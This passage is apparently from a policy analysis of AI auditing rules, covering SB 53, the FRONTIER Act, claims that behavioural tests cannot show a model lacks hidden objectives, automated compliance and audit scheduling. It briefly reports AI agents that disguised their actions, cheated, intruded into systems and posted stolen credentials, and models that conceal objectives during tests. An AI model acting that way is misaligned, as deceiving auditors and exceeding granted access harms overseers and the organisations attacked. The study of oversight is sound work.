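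Ball doubts that officials can write good safety standards and thinks that trying would probably make safety practices worse. But he considers it a defect that California's law, SB 53, provides no check on whether developers follow their own published plans. When OpenAI released a coding model in early 2026, an advocacy group accused it within a day of breaking SB 53, and no trusted body could settle the dispute. Ball would leave such checks to private bodies under public oversight. He discloses ties to Fathom and an AI auditing institute, and a small stake in an AI insurance company. He lists ways his proposal could fail, including capture by the industry and audits that become a formality.

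Ball and most safety advocates would both have outsiders check that a company does what it has promised, and the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit of large developers checks only that. They disagree mainly about who should decide whether the promises are adequate. The DeepMind review partly supports the advocates on this point, because a company could follow a plan perfectly while the argument behind it depended on an undefined term. The review also shows that finding such gaps takes safety engineering expertise more than access to secrets, and governments can hire people with that expertise from aviation and nuclear power.

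### Rules that ask for more than tests can show

Even a competent auditor may be unable to provide the assurance a law seeks. Seth and Sankarapu examined 21 laws, treaties, guidelines and other policies in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (May 2026). They argue that many of these assume that evidence can show a model has no hidden objectives or will not escape control, while auditors mostly see only the model's behaviour. A model that conceals an objective during a test leaves the same record as a model without one.

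Such a test has a detection rate equal to its false alarm rate, so its result leaves the odds unchanged and the test is worth nothing. The argument does not apply to claims that a test can settle directly, such as whether a model can perform a dangerous task, and Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural evidence for those. They want laws to limit the weight of behavioural evidence for other claims, and developers to extend voluntary access so that auditors can examine a model's internal activity and compare it before and after training.

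Their ratings depend a good deal on judgement. They compare the access each policy implicitly requires with the access evaluators routinely had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. They judge that current tools cannot close the gap for SB 53, although a developer can comply with SB 53 by publishing its own assessment. They judge that the EU's gap can be closed, and since August the Commission has been legally able to demand deeper access than those agreements gave.

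The claim that a concealing model leaves an identical record also describes a worst case. The agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to disguise their actions but discussed their cheating openly in their written reasoning. Internal access might not provide the missing proof either. Seth and Sankarapu cite lie detectors that scored 0.96 or higher, but Goyal and colleagues' detectors fell to 0.67 on unfamiliar kinds of lies. Nobody can yet prove that a model has no hidden objective, so developers could not comply with a law that demanded such proof. It would be more honest to require specified tests and to state how much doubt remains after a clean result.

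### Automated compliance

In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) argue that AI systems will do much of the work of complying, which will change the costs in this dispute. Agents could run safety tests, search for flaws, monitor for incidents, draft reports and answer a regulator's letters. People would still have to do physical tasks, such as guarding a data centre.

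O'Keefe and Frazier, who usually disagree about how much to regulate AI, propose an "automatability trigger", under which a rule takes effect only once AI can automate compliance cheaply enough. Small companies would then face less of a disadvantage, and legislators could pass a rule early without imposing its full cost at once. O'Keefe and Frazier use older rules to illustrate how burdensome compliance can be. California estimated that companies would spend about $55 billion on initial compliance with its privacy law, and the average federal environmental impact statement took 1,675 days, according to a 2014 government report.

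Waiting makes sense only if an audit currently costs more than it is worth. In the main example, the single test was worth 6.1 and cost 3, so a regulator that waited a year for a lower price would lose 3.1 in that year. If the test cost 8, waiting would save 1.9. The trigger could also bring a rule on AI into force only after the release of the systems it was supposed to cover, because those may be the systems able to automate compliance.

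The Hugging Face investigation suggests how far automation has come. The researchers could not have finished in the time they had without AI analysts, but they struggled to check the analysts' work. Automating a developer's paperwork does not by itself make it more believable. If a developer's own model runs the tests and writes the report, an outsider has to check that model too. O'Keefe and Frazier recommend automating the regulator's work as well, which would help most if the regulator used models from a different company.

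### A fixed audit twice a year

According to Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026), the June draft required an audit of each large developer every six months. The official summary mentions the audits but gives no interval. Whatever the final wording, the draft rule is a good test for the models because it makes audits mandatory and fixes their frequency.

That is a real gain, because in the main example 35 percent of unsafe developers lie when the regulator cannot promise to inspect. The draft would also have made developers pay for the audits, so funding would not have depended on an agency's yearly budget.

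A developer that knows the audit dates can lie about the models it knows won't be inspected. Suppose it releases six models a year, each with the stakes of the main example, and each audit examines only the newest model. Two releases are certain to be inspected, so the developer reports honestly on those, but it can safely lie about the other four. The regulator loses 40 on those four and spends 5.4 on the audits, or 45.4 in total. A regulator that made no promise to audit but inspected without warning would lose about 21.

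The same two audits work far better if each one examines a release chosen at random from the three since the last audit. Every release then has a one in three chance of inspection. With a penalty of 100, this deters lying even if a caught developer keeps its gain of 20, as long as the detection rate stays above 0.6. The total loss falls to 5.4, all of it the cost of the audits. To keep detection that high, the law would have to require the developer to preserve old models and records.

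A fixed schedule also wastes audits on developers whose models are far behind the leaders'. The June draft covered every frontier developer with revenue above $500 million, regardless of how advanced its models were. If five lagging developers each have a prior of only 0.005, auditing all of them twice a year would cost about 30, while approving their models unaudited would lose about 5. The FRONTIER Act reduces this waste by reserving continuous assessment for the companies that spend the most.

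Scheduled audits can also miss an incident at the right company. OpenAI's agents left their first message on 12 May, and OpenAI's security team detected the intrusion on 19 July. A six-monthly audit on an unrelated date would have had about a 37 percent chance of falling between the two, and about a 2 percent chance of falling during the four-day attack on Hugging Face. Audits of this depth are also slow. At the pace of METR's four-company assessment, two a year would take about six months in total, so much more frequent audits would amount to having auditors there permanently. It would cost less to add a rule that a serious internal alert brings the next audit forward. The alert of 27 June came 13 days before an agent posted the first working Hugging Face credentials to the board.
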